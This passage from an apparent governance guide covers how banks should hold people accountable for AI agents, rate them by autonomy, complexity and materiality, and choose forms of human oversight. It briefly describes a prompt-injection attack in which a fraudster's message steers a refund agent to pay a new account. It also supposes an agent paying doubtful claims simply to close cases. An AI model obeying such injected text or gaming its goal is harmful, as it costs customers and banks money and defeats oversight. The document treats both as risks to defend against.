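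The FCA is unlikely to replace the examples with rules soon. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee that the regulator did not intend to introduce "prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP's article *AI regulation in financial services*. Because the binding duty is broad and the detailed advice is optional, a bank has to work out what the duty requires for a particular agent and be able to explain its answer.

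### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

The UK also holds individuals to account. Its binding Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires a firm to give each of its most senior people a written statement of their responsibilities. The regulators approve these people before they take up their posts. Under the certification part, the firm itself must check each year that certain other staff are fit for their jobs.

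Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can take action against a person if it proves that the firm breached a requirement while she was a senior manager there, that she was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

The duplicate refunds described earlier cost the invented bank about £570,000 in 60 working days. A bank does not necessarily breach a rule by losing its own money, but an investigation could find that its controls were inadequate and that this was a breach. Whether the head of operations faced action could then depend on her own conduct. She would have a reasonable defence if she had approved the agent on the basis of competent testing, required alerts for repeated refunds and acted on the first alert. Her defence would be poor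 if she had never asked who would notice a change in a tool's data, or if she had received a warning in week two and left it for the quarterly review.

Under the regulators' conduct rules, a senior manager must also take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and must oversee how that person does the work. An AI agent is not a person in law and holds no regulated post, so a manager who gives it refunds to handle is using a tool rather than delegating to a person. She and the people she appoints to run the agent remain responsible.

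A bank remains responsible for an agent it buys from a vendor. FCA rules leave a bank fully responsible for its regulatory obligations when it outsources an important function. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, binding since January 2025, similarly keeps financial firms fully responsible when they use technology suppliers. A contract may let the bank recover money from the vendor after a failure, but the bank must still answer to customers and supervisors.

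A case that predates AI agents shows how this works for an individual. In April 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. SABIS, a company in the same group, had built the platform and relied on many subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed the outsourcing. Among other things, he had relied on SABIS's assurances that its subcontractors were ready without sufficiently checking the basis for those assurances. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

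The regulator expected Abarca to question the assurances the bank was about to rely on, not to inspect the code himself. A manager is in a similar position if she accepts a vendor's claim that its agent is "99% accurate" without asking what the vendor measured, whose cases it used, and what happened in the other 1%.

The FCA intends to use the same regime for agents, Rusu said in a December 2025 Reuters interview, published in The Star as *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She identified the speed at which agents act as a main source of new risk. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, left the regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman nevertheless expects clarification of how both apply to autonomous AI.

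According to Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review accepted that both regimes would come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. Another law firm's summary, Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*, highlights the complicated division of accountability between firms, senior managers, suppliers and model developers. If a vendor changes a model without telling the bank and the disputes agent starts paying false claims, several companies have contributed to the loss, but the regime covers only the bank's own people.

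One objection is that this may be unfair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people near an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The danger is greater for a junior reviewer with 14 seconds per case than for the executive who set that pace. The reasonable-steps test reduces this danger because it considers what the manager could have done and focuses on people with the power to change the system. It works less well if nobody inside the bank could have discovered what the vendor had changed, although the executive still chose to depend on a vendor that would not disclose its changes.

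### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

Supervisors in different countries have no common rulebook for agents. In the United States, SR 26-2 does not cover agents, while Singapore's financial regulator has drawn up its own AI guidelines. The closest they have to a shared text is the report the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published on 15 October 2026.

The FSB assessed AI's implications for financial stability in 2017 and 2024. It published a draft of its sound practices on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. The FSB (2026) lists a range of respondents, including the American Bankers Association, an AI standards laboratory and a company that insures AI risks.

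The report, like all FSB decisions, is not binding. The draft calls its 12 practices a "menu" and says they are not intended to set an international standard. The final version presents them as a practical toolkit that firms can adapt to their own circumstances, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). But the draft also "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices, and Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence supervisors.

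That prediction seems right, because many of the people behind the report also lead supervision in their own countries. Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for it, is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. If a bank treats the report as optional, examiners could still ask the questions it raises.

Practice 10 of the Financial Stability Board's June draft called for "appropriate and effective human oversight", suited to how material, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. According to InfoCom, the final version keeps those five factors. They give firms reasons to treat two agents differently, but no formula for deciding how much oversight each needs. A bank could agree that an agent is highly autonomous and moderately complex and still not know whether a person should approve each payment.

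The draft's supporting text gives more practical help. It describes several forms of oversight, from approval of every decision to a "kill switch" that stops the system. It recommends that the people who monitor an AI system after launch should not be those who designed it, and that the firm should document who is responsible at each stage. When a firm buys a system, it should ask how far the design allows effective oversight and what the vendor will oversee, for example when it releases a new version. Even if machines do most of the monitoring, the firm and its people remain accountable.

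The FSB strengthened the text on agents before October. CNA reported that it did so because of the comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Two changes concern oversight.

The first concerns approval. The draft listed possible boundaries for agents, such as human approval at "appropriate checkpoints" for high-risk actions or for steps outside the agent's original scope, and approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. These were examples in a long list of steps that some firms take. In the final report, the FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and it calls more intensive oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses.

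The change is limited, since the idea of approval was already there. A vague arrangement in which staff "approve refunds where appropriate" is now harder to defend. With a trigger, the bank must write down the condition in advance, such as a refund over £2,000, so that anyone can later check whether the agent stopped for approval. The FSB lets the bank set the amount.

The other change removed an analogy. The draft had ended its advice on agents by suggesting that firms adapt human resources controls to them in a way that "treats them as synthetic employees". The analogy made some practical sense because an agent, like a new employee, needs an identity, limited access to systems, a named supervisor and a way to withdraw its access when it leaves service. But controls on employees also rely on their judgement and their wish to keep their jobs, which an agent may lack. A clerk told to close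 disputes quickly will usually understand that she should not pay doubtful claims merely to finish them, and she knows that she could lose her job if she does. An agent given the same instruction may pay doubtful claims because that is the fastest way to close a case.

According to PYMNTS, the FSB instead tells firms in its final report that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is better advice for someone designing oversight because it gives her reason to test how the agent interprets an instruction before relying on it, and to remove its permission to take actions the bank cannot tolerate. Dropping the analogy also avoids suggesting that the agent could carry some of the responsibility.

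### Should the rules mention agents at all?

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board favoured a proportionate, risk-based and technology-neutral approach to AI risks. A technology-neutral rule sets the result a firm must achieve, whatever system it uses.

There is a good case for technology-neutral rules. A customer who loses £5,000 is equally harmed whether an agent, a spreadsheet or a clerk sent it to the wrong account. Rules that name a technology lead to arguments about definitions, and a vendor could relabel an agent as an "assistant" to escape them. They also become outdated quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most banks had heard of agents, and its main duties for lenders will not apply until more than six years later. In its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the UK government also favours the regulators' neutral approach over new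 regimes for AI.

However, nobody knows exactly what technology-neutral principles mean for a new technology until a regulator or court decides. Article 22 of the GDPR, which is largely technology-neutral, applied from May 2018, but lenders and credit agencies did not learn that a score could count as a decision until the SCHUFA ruling more than five years later.

UK Finance (2025), which represents UK banks and payment firms, told regulators that it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, particularly on liability, definitions and human oversight. The lobby group TheCityUK reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members wanted targeted clarity on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, but disagreed about how to get it. Some saw value in non-binding scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to provide clarification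 only where there was evidence of a defined problem.

The trade bodies have an obvious interest in flexible rules, but their requests for clarity go somewhat against it, because a clear example also gives supervisors a standard to hold firms to. The FCA and the FSB offer a workable compromise, in which the same duty applies to every technology and the examples are specific to agents. It will work only if they keep the examples up to date and say plainly when a firm's arrangements fall short.

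### A refused loan and a refused refund

Suppose the invented bank has a subsidiary in the EU that runs two agents. A lending agent collects an applicant's payslips, buys a score from a credit agency and refuses her an €8,000 loan. The disputes agent refuses to refund an €84 payment that another customer says he did not authorise. No employee reviews either case before the refusal goes out.

The loan falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank might obtain the applicant's explicit consent or argue that automation is necessary for the contract, an exception that EU data protection authorities read narrowly. Either way, the applicant can demand that a person intervene. If the agent's refusal depended heavily on the purchased score, the credit agency may have made an automated decision of its own, as in SCHUFA.

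The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives her further rights, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess her creditworthiness, she can obtain an explanation, express her view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the bank refuses her, it must tell her about these rights. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require the bank to assign competent people to oversee the agent, whether or not anyone complains.

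The refund is harder to classify under Article 22, which applies if the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect. The bank could argue that €84 is too little to matter. The customer could answer that denying him money the law entitles him to is a legal effect at any amount. The Austrian case, which involved a €10-a-month contract, at least shows that such disputes can reach the Court over small sums. The customer's argument seems stronger, although the question is not settled. A prudent bank would offer human review of every refused refund to avoid the dispute.

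The AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover the refund, because the agent is not assessing whether the customer can repay a loan. That could change if the bank used the agent's fraud assessment to judge his next credit application. Payment law matters more here. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and reports them to the authorities. The bank must also prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used his card is not necessarily enough. If the agent refuses the refund only because the purchase resembles his usual spending, the bank has probably not met that burden.

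| Source | Status | Refused loan | Refused refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Applies | Probably applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Binding through national law | Applies | Does not apply |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Will apply | Will not normally apply |
| Payment Services Directive | Binding through national law | Does not apply | Applies if the payment was unauthorised |
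| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding | Applies to technology suppliers | Applies to technology suppliers |
| FSB sound practices | Not binding | Relevant | Relevant |

FINRA's rules do not apply to either case because neither involves a US brokerage. If the refund customer were in the UK, the bank would have to follow Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the UK's similar payment rules and the Consumer Duty. A senior manager would also be accountable for the operation.

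Adding a clerk removes only some of the bank's legal obligations. If she properly examines a loan application before refusing it, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The AI Act still does, because a system that only helps her assess creditworthiness is normally high-risk too. And if she wrongly refuses a customer €84, the bank still owes him the money.

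## Rating an agent by autonomy, complexity and materiality

The law does not specify how closely a bank must oversee an agent that can refuse a customer's refund, and the Financial Stability Board names factors to consider without saying how to weigh them. A bank therefore needs its own method of rating agents. Different teams should be able to apply it consistently, and an outsider should be able to check the result.

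Staff can start by listing every action the agent can take. They then identify the worst plausible result of each action, rate the agent's autonomy, complexity and materiality, and record their reasons. They should keep to this order, because someone who has already decided on a "medium" rating may list only the actions that support it.

### Actions and their worst plausible results

The list covers everything the agent's tools and permissions allow, including actions its designers never expect it to take. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), cross-industry guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this range the "action-space". The disputes agent's usual twelve steps include one payment and one email, but its database access may also let it change a customer's address, and its email tool may accept any recipient. Whoever compiles the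 list should read the permissions in the software, because a description of the usual workflow would omit these extra actions.

A worst plausible result is one that a single misjudgement, a known type of attack or a repeated fault could cause, given the limits the software already enforces. If the bank's payment interface refuses to refund more than the disputed transaction, a £500,000 refund of an £84 payment is not plausible. Without that check, the bank would have to list such a refund, even though the average refund is £158.

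| What the disputes agent can do | Worst plausible result | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | It reads private messages that the case does not require | No |
| Block a card | A customer abroad cannot pay for a hotel | The block, but not the night without a room |
| Pay a refund | It sends £5,000 to a fraudster's account | Only if the money is still there |
| Refuse a refund | A customer goes without money the bank owes her | Mostly, if she complains |
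| Email a customer | It sends one customer's payment history to another | No |
| Write the case file | A false entry misleads the next investigator | Yes, if someone notices |

Staff should also consider what happens if the same error repeats until someone notices. One wrong £60 refund is a minor problem, but a fault in every small refund would affect 225 cases an hour, worth £13,500 in total.

For attacks, IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which staff follow untrusted data through the whole system. The customer's message is untrusted. A fraudster could write in it that the bank has verified his new account and must send the refund there, and the model might treat this as the bank's instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Someone who checked the message inbox and the payment interface separately might find nothing wrong with either. Tracing the data from one to the other would show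 that the message can influence where the bank sends the refund.

### Rating autonomy

Researchers have published several scales for autonomy, so a bank does not have to invent one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. For the disputes agent, with a bank investigator as the user, they would look like this:

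- **Operator:** the investigator runs the case and asks the agent for help, such as finding earlier payments to the gym.
- **Collaborator:** the two share the planning and the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads but asks for her views, for example on whether the billing company and the gym count as one merchant.
- **Approver:** the agent works alone and contacts her only if it gets stuck or needs her to sign off a specified action.
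- **Observer:** the agent does everything, and she can only read its logs or use an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents built in-house, adopts all five of their levels.

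A bank needs to adjust the scale because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the disputes agent, that would be the customer, who has no control over how the bank runs the agent. The bank should rate the role of its own staff instead.

IMDA uses a condensed, four-level version that omits the consultant. At the lowest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can intervene at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, or when something fails. At the highest, it needs no approval, though staff may audit its actions afterwards. This version suits an overseer better because it ranks agents by when a person must approve their actions.

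The two versions can give the same agent quite different ratings. If an agent prepares payments on its own and stops for a person to approve each one, Feng and colleagues' scale puts it at the fourth of five levels, where the person is an approver. IMDA's scale probably puts it at the second of four. Labels from other scales can be just as misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is the AI and contributes only when a person invokes it. A bank should therefore record which scale it used as well as the level.

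The bank should also rate autonomy at the actions that matter most. The disputes agent reads records without approval in every version of its design. Adding a clerk's approval before the payment would change the risk a great deal, but it would barely change a rating averaged over all twelve steps.

Another scale, from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), adds a level for agents that can pass some of their authority to other agents as well as act alone within set limits. If the disputes agent could ask a second agent to pay a refund, requiring the disputes agent to stop for approval would be of little use unless the second agent had to stop too.

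Feng and colleagues also propose a test for autonomy. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then add more help in each round until it reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. This fits poorly with their view that autonomy is a design choice, because the test measures what the agent can do alone and a bank needs to rate what it lets the agent do. The bank can still use the test to check whether it has allowed too much autonomy. For example, if the disputes agent needs an investigator's advice to decide disputes correctly, the bank should not let it work without her.

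### Rating complexity and materiality

Complexity depends on the number of steps and tools, links to other agents, how well staff can explain the results, and how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Steps, tools and links are easy to count, but the counts do not show how the parts interact. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent could pass its own tests, and the company would still promise customers refunds that it then blocked.

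Staff can measure variation directly. Suppose they run 200 closed cases through the disputes agent five times each, and in 14 cases the runs disagree about whether to pay. The customer's refund then depends partly on chance in at least 7% of cases. It matters less if the runs check the records in a different order but reach the same decision.

To test explainability, the bank could give an experienced investigator the logs of 20 cases and ask her why the agent decided as it did. She should work from the recorded actions and evidence, because an explanation generated by the model might be convincing but have little to do with the decision. Her task is harder when a vendor runs the agent and discloses little about it, which IMDA counts as a separate source of risk.

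Materiality depends on the money at stake, the number of customers affected, any effect on their legal rights, and whether the work supports a critical function, meaning a service such as payments that many people or other firms rely on and cannot do without. It also depends on whether the agent's actions can be reversed. SR 26-2, the US model guidance, derives materiality from exposure and purpose, which do not directly capture whether a bank can recover a payment. In IMDA's example, an agent can easily rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but an email to someone outside the firm is much harder to take back.

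The most serious factor should determine the materiality rating. If the bank averaged the factors, an agent that could wrongly close one customer's account might get a low rating because the error would involve little money and affect only one person.

A bank could combine all this in scales like these. The autonomy ratings follow IMDA's four levels, and the other two columns are invented for this example.

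| Rating | Autonomy | Complexity | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action | Fixed steps with the same result each time | Trivial harm that staff can easily correct |
| 2 | A person approves every significant action, such as any payment | A few tools, with results that staff can readily explain | Small losses to a few customers, which the firm can repair in full |
| 3 | A person approves only critical actions, such as payments above a set amount | The agent chooses its steps, results vary, and explaining them takes investigation | Serious loss to some customers, smaller losses to many, or an effect on legal rights |
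| 4 | The agent needs no approval | Interacting agents or hidden workings make behaviour hard to predict even after testing | Harm that money cannot readily repair, or a threat to the firm or a critical function |

Words such as "serious" and "many" can be read differently, so each bank would need to define them with its own figures. For example, a bank could treat an error as affecting "many" customers if it could reach 500 in a day.

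### Singapore's guidance on assessing risk

Singapore has two sets of guidance relevant to these ratings. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and every form of AI. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of that institution's risk.

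The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that factors in the required risk assessment include the potential consequences of poor performance and the autonomy the institution grants the tool. MAS expects closer scrutiny and stronger controls for uses with a high impact on customers, such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting. Where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm, basic policies are enough, such as a ban on entering confidential information. MAS's examples of these uses are drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. A bank should still check what such a tool can do, because an assistant that sends emails itself poses a different risk from one that drafts them for staff to send.

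The November 2025 draft listed impact, complexity and reliance, according to the MAS press release carried by Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Impact resembles materiality, but reliance differs from autonomy, because a bank can rely heavily on an agent that has little autonomy. If the bank dismissed its human investigators, for example, cases would pile up whenever the disputes agent broke down, even if a clerk approved every refund. A bank that rates autonomy should therefore ask separately what would happen if the agent stopped working, and count the answer under materiality.

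Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, The Business Times reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle and the institution's capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank could therefore know for a year that an agent is high-risk before MAS expects the full set of controls. That delay would be hard to defend to a customer who lost money in the meantime. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need further guidance on agents.

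The other document is the IMDA framework, which Singapore's digital development minister launched at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the January version, the risk of an agent's actions depended on factors such as their scope and reversibility and the agent's autonomy. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added system complexity and the use of outside suppliers as factors.

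The revised version groups the factors by whether they affect the severity or the likelihood of harm. Severity depends on how much error the use case can tolerate, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, and the scope and reversibility of its actions. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to external systems, and whether an outside party provides or operates the agent. Materiality therefore corresponds roughly to severity, while autonomy and complexity correspond to likelihood.

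IMDA's classification of autonomy seems incomplete. Autonomy can make an error more likely, but it also affects how far the error spreads before anyone intervenes. If the fault in small refunds began at nine o'clock and a clerk had to approve the first batch at ten, the bank could limit the loss to about £13,500. If nobody had to approve anything until the end of the day, the bank could lose £108,000.

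IMDA includes a worked example from Dayos, a company that sells business automation software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was feasible. The agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. In the middle tier (30%), the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

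Rating each type of request separately is a good idea because one agent can do both harmless and dangerous work. But Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the lowest tier and describes them as fully reversible. In a bank, an impostor who obtained a new password could read a customer's records within minutes, and cancelling the password later would not undo that. Dayos also asks about feasibility. If nobody can review a dangerous action in time, the bank has a reason to withhold the action from the agent, not to let the agent take it alone.

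### Why a total score misleads

Adding the three ratings together can be misleading. For example, a research agent reads public company reports and writes background notes for staff, who are not allowed to use them for advice or trading. It works alone unless a page requires a login, chooses its own sources and produces different notes each time. The bank rates it 3 for autonomy, 3 for complexity and 1 for materiality.

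A treasury payment agent follows a fixed procedure to prepare the bank's large payments to other banks, and a treasurer approves each one. It gets 2 for autonomy and 1 for complexity, but 4 for materiality, because a single £40 million payment to the wrong account could threaten the bank's ability to meet its other obligations that day.

| Agent | Autonomy | Complexity | Materiality | Total | Product |
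|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Meeting-notes agent | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Treasury payment agent | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The ratings for each of the three agents add up to 7, though only one agent could cause the bank serious harm. Multiplying the ratings does not help, because the research agent then gets the highest risk score.

The ratings are ordered, but the steps between them are not equal. Moving from 3 to 4 for materiality might mean going from a £5,000 loss to a £40 million one, while moving from 2 to 1 for complexity might mean removing a tool. If a firm adds the ratings together, these two changes cancel out.

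With three ratings from 1 to 4, there are 64 possible combinations. Twelve of them total 7, and their materiality ranges from 1 to 4. If the bank wanted a threshold low enough to include every agent with a materiality of 4, it would have to set it at 6, because such an agent could be rated 1, 1, 4. But 54 of the 64 combinations reach 6, so the threshold would separate very little. (Real agents will not be spread evenly over the combinations, but the problem remains.)

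A better rule is to let any single severe rating set a minimum level of control. The treasury agent is rated 4 for materiality, so its payments would need strict control no matter how simple the agent is. The research agent has no 4s, so it could follow the bank's ordinary procedures.

Applied crudely, this rule has faults of its own. The meeting-notes agent also has a 4, for autonomy, and it would be wasteful to control it as strictly as the treasury agent. The minimum should therefore depend on which rating is severe:

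- a 4 for autonomy requires logs, monitoring and a tested way to stop the agent;
- a 4 for complexity requires tests of whole cases and a gradual launch;
- a 4 for materiality requires approval or a technical limit before any action that could cause the severe harm.

Another fault is that an agent rated 3, 3, 3 would not trigger any minimum, although several moderate problems together can be worse than one severe one. The bank could add a rule that a materiality of 3 combined with a 3 or 4 for autonomy or complexity also calls for stronger control. The line between 3 and 4 matters a lot, so a team that wants to launch an agent has a reason to argue for 3. Teams have a similar reason to lower a total by a point, but a dispute over a single rating is at least about a written definition that an independent reviewer can check.

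### Rating the disputes agent

Suppose the disputes team wants the agent to pay every refund without approval. The agent's autonomy would be 4, even if a manager reads a summary each evening, because the agent will already have paid the refunds by then.

The agent's complexity rating is 3. It takes about 12 steps, chooses which of several tools to use and in what order, and sometimes reaches different decisions on the same case, though an investigator can usually reconstruct its reasons from the log. It does not work with other agents. If the bank connected it to one that negotiated with merchants, the rating would probably rise to 4.

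Materiality is harder to rate. A repeated fault could affect 1,800 customers in a day, a wrong refusal could deny a customer money that the law entitles her to, and the bank might not recover a £5,000 payment to a fraudster. Any of these risks justifies a 3, although the head of operations might propose a 2 because 90% of refunds are under £200 and those refunds average £60. A 4 seems too high, because the bank can compensate the customers it harms, and even a whole day's refunds, £316,000, would not threaten a bank of any size.

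The agent therefore rates 4 for autonomy, 3 for complexity and 3 for materiality. An autonomy rating of 4 requires monitoring and a tested way to stop the agent, and combined with a materiality rating of 3, it also calls for stronger control.

Along with the three numbers, the bank should record the list of actions, the worst result of each, the evidence for each rating, and the names of the people who proposed and challenged it. The record should also state what would change the rating, so that staff know when to rate the agent again. For materiality, the entry might read: "3, because a repeated fault could reach 1,800 customers a day. Operations proposed 2. The rating would rise to 4 if the payment interface stopped checking the refund against the original payment." If the head of operations turns out to be right, staff can use the record to see which assumption was wrong.

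The bank should rate the agent again after choosing its controls. Risk managers call the first rating inherent and the second residual. The bank should record both so that nobody removes a control because of the low rating it produced. Suppose the bank makes a clerk approve every refund, which lowers the agent's autonomy rating from 4 to 2. A year later, a new manager who sees only the 2 might conclude that the agent needs little oversight and remove the approval step. If the record also shows the inherent rating of 4 and lists the clerk's approval as the reason for the 2, she can see that removing the step would return the rating to 4.

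### Does the type of technology matter?

An agent's rating on these scales doesn't depend on whether it uses a large language model, a simpler model or fixed rules. Some regulators and policy specialists think that what a system may do, and what happens if it goes wrong, matters more than the technology behind it. The OCC takes a similar view when it compares a simple payment agent with a sophisticated drafting tool.

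Chia Der Jiun, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said at a conference in October 2026 that agents need controls on matters such as authority, permissions and identity (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). At the same conference, Norberto de Andrade, a policy adviser to a digital currencies group, argued that rules should address a technology's effects, regardless of its type.

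The same model can need more oversight in one use than in another because it has more authority there. If a firm uses one vendor's model both to summarise meetings and to pay refunds, the refunds need more oversight, since a misread sentence could lead to a wrong payment rather than a poor summary.

The reverse test is less favourable to the argument. Suppose the bank could pay small refunds with either the disputes agent or a program that follows fixed rules. Both have the same authority, and each gets 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong. Programmers can find the faulty rule in the program, correct it and work out which other cases it affected. The agent might decide the same claim differently if the wording changed slightly, and a fraudster's message might steer it in a way that no test case covered. Its 2% error rate is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave next month than the program's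 is. But the program is not always safer, because a faulty rule will fail in every case it applies to.

The argument is right about how much harm a system can do, and therefore about the minimum level of control. It goes too far if it means technology is irrelevant, because technology affects how likely the harm is and which tests and controls will work. The complexity rating should account for technology, so a bank does not need a separate category for "AI".

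### Changing a rating by design

Autonomy is the easiest of the three ratings for a bank to change. Requiring approval for refunds above a set amount lowers the disputes agent's autonomy from 4 to 3, and requiring it for every refund lowers the rating to 2. The agent still investigates 2,000 cases a day with the same model and tools, but customers may wait longer and the bank must pay the reviewers.

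Complexity takes more work to reduce. The bank could remove tools the agent rarely needs, or make it follow a fixed order of checks. Either change would make the agent's behaviour easier to test, but it might lose the flexibility that let it solve the gym case.

A bank can rarely lower materiality without narrowing what the agent is used for. If it restricted the disputes agent to refunds under £200, people would have to handle the other 200 cases a day, which account for £208,000, or 66% of the money. Even then, materiality would stay at 3, because a fault could still affect 1,800 customers and the agent could wrongly refuse their claims. To reach 2, the bank might have to limit the agent to a small group of customers and let only people refuse claims, which would remove much of the reason for using it.

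Reversibility is a partial exception. If the bank held each refund for a day, staff could cancel a wrong payment before the money left, and the agent could still handle every case. But customers would wait a day longer, and where the law sets a deadline for the refund, the bank might miss it. The delay also wouldn't help a customer whose claim the agent had wrongly refused.

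## Choosing the form and amount of human oversight

The disputes agent needs stronger control because of its ratings (4 for autonomy, 3 for complexity and 3 for materiality), but the bank still has to decide who should review which refunds, and when. The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists several forms of oversight and lets firms choose among them. Besides materiality and risk, a firm can consider the law, technical feasibility and how well it uses its resources, so cost is one legitimate consideration.

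### What each form can and cannot do

With a human-in-the-loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. At the bank, an investigator would see the proposed £84 refund and the evidence for it before step 10, and could refuse it. The draft suggests this form where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Its drawbacks are that the reviewers' work grows with the number of cases and every customer has to wait. Approving each step instead of each case would take even more work. At one minute per step, the disputes agent's 24,000 steps a day would occupy 50 people.

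Human-in-the-loop oversight fails when approval becomes a formality or when the bank asks for it at the wrong point. If the agent blocks a customer's card at step 3 but doesn't wait for approval until step 10, even a careful review comes too late for a customer who is trying to pay for a hotel.

In human-on-the-loop oversight, the agent acts while a person watches and intervenes when needed. She might see running totals and a queue of flagged cases. In the draft's example, a chatbot handles routine enquiries and software alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. The staff time required depends mainly on the number of alerts. For example, 60 alerts a day at five minutes each would take five hours. But she may see a payment only after the money has gone, and may never see a case that raised no alert.

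Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objects that the draft's example triggers, such as a low confidence score, come from the system that people are supposed to oversee. If the disputes agent confidently matches a payment to the wrong company, its score will not alert anyone. This is a good objection to relying on confidence scores, but it does not rule out this form of oversight, because the draft also allows for periodic intervention. A bank can choose cases to review at random or compare refunds with the merchants' records, and neither method depends on the agent's confidence.

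With a human-in-command, people set the agent's goals, limits and degree of autonomy but don't review individual actions. The draft intends this form for highly autonomous systems such as agents. The head of operations might review monthly figures for refunds, complaints and errors, then lower a limit or remove a tool. This takes a few hours of senior staff time, regardless of how many cases the agent handles. However, it reacts slowly and cannot protect an individual customer from a mistake. If she sees only averages, she may also miss a fault that affects one kind of case.

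The draft uses "AI-in-the-loop" for AI that helps people oversee other AI. A second system could check the disputes agent's cases and send suspicious ones to an investigator, who might be able to act before the money leaves. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with a similar idea, "AI as a judge".

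Much of the work in AI-assisted oversight comes from false alarms. Suppose the checking system flags 80% of the day's 47 or so wrong cases, but also 5% of the correct ones. Investigators would receive about 38 real problems and 98 false alarms, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 11 hours. They would not see the other nine wrong cases, which the checking system missed, perhaps because it runs on the same model as the system it checks and made the same mistake.

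Customer appeal, which the draft calls contestability, relies on the customer to find the error. An employee sees the case file and the customer's objection, and can reverse the decision after it has taken effect. Appeals cost the bank little because most customers never make one. Some do not know they can, or are too ill or busy. Almost no overpayments are found through appeals. Where the law gives customers a right to contest a decision, the bank must offer appeals whatever other forms of oversight it chooses.

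The draft also lists a kill switch, which halts or restricts the agent but does not help anyone judge a single refund.

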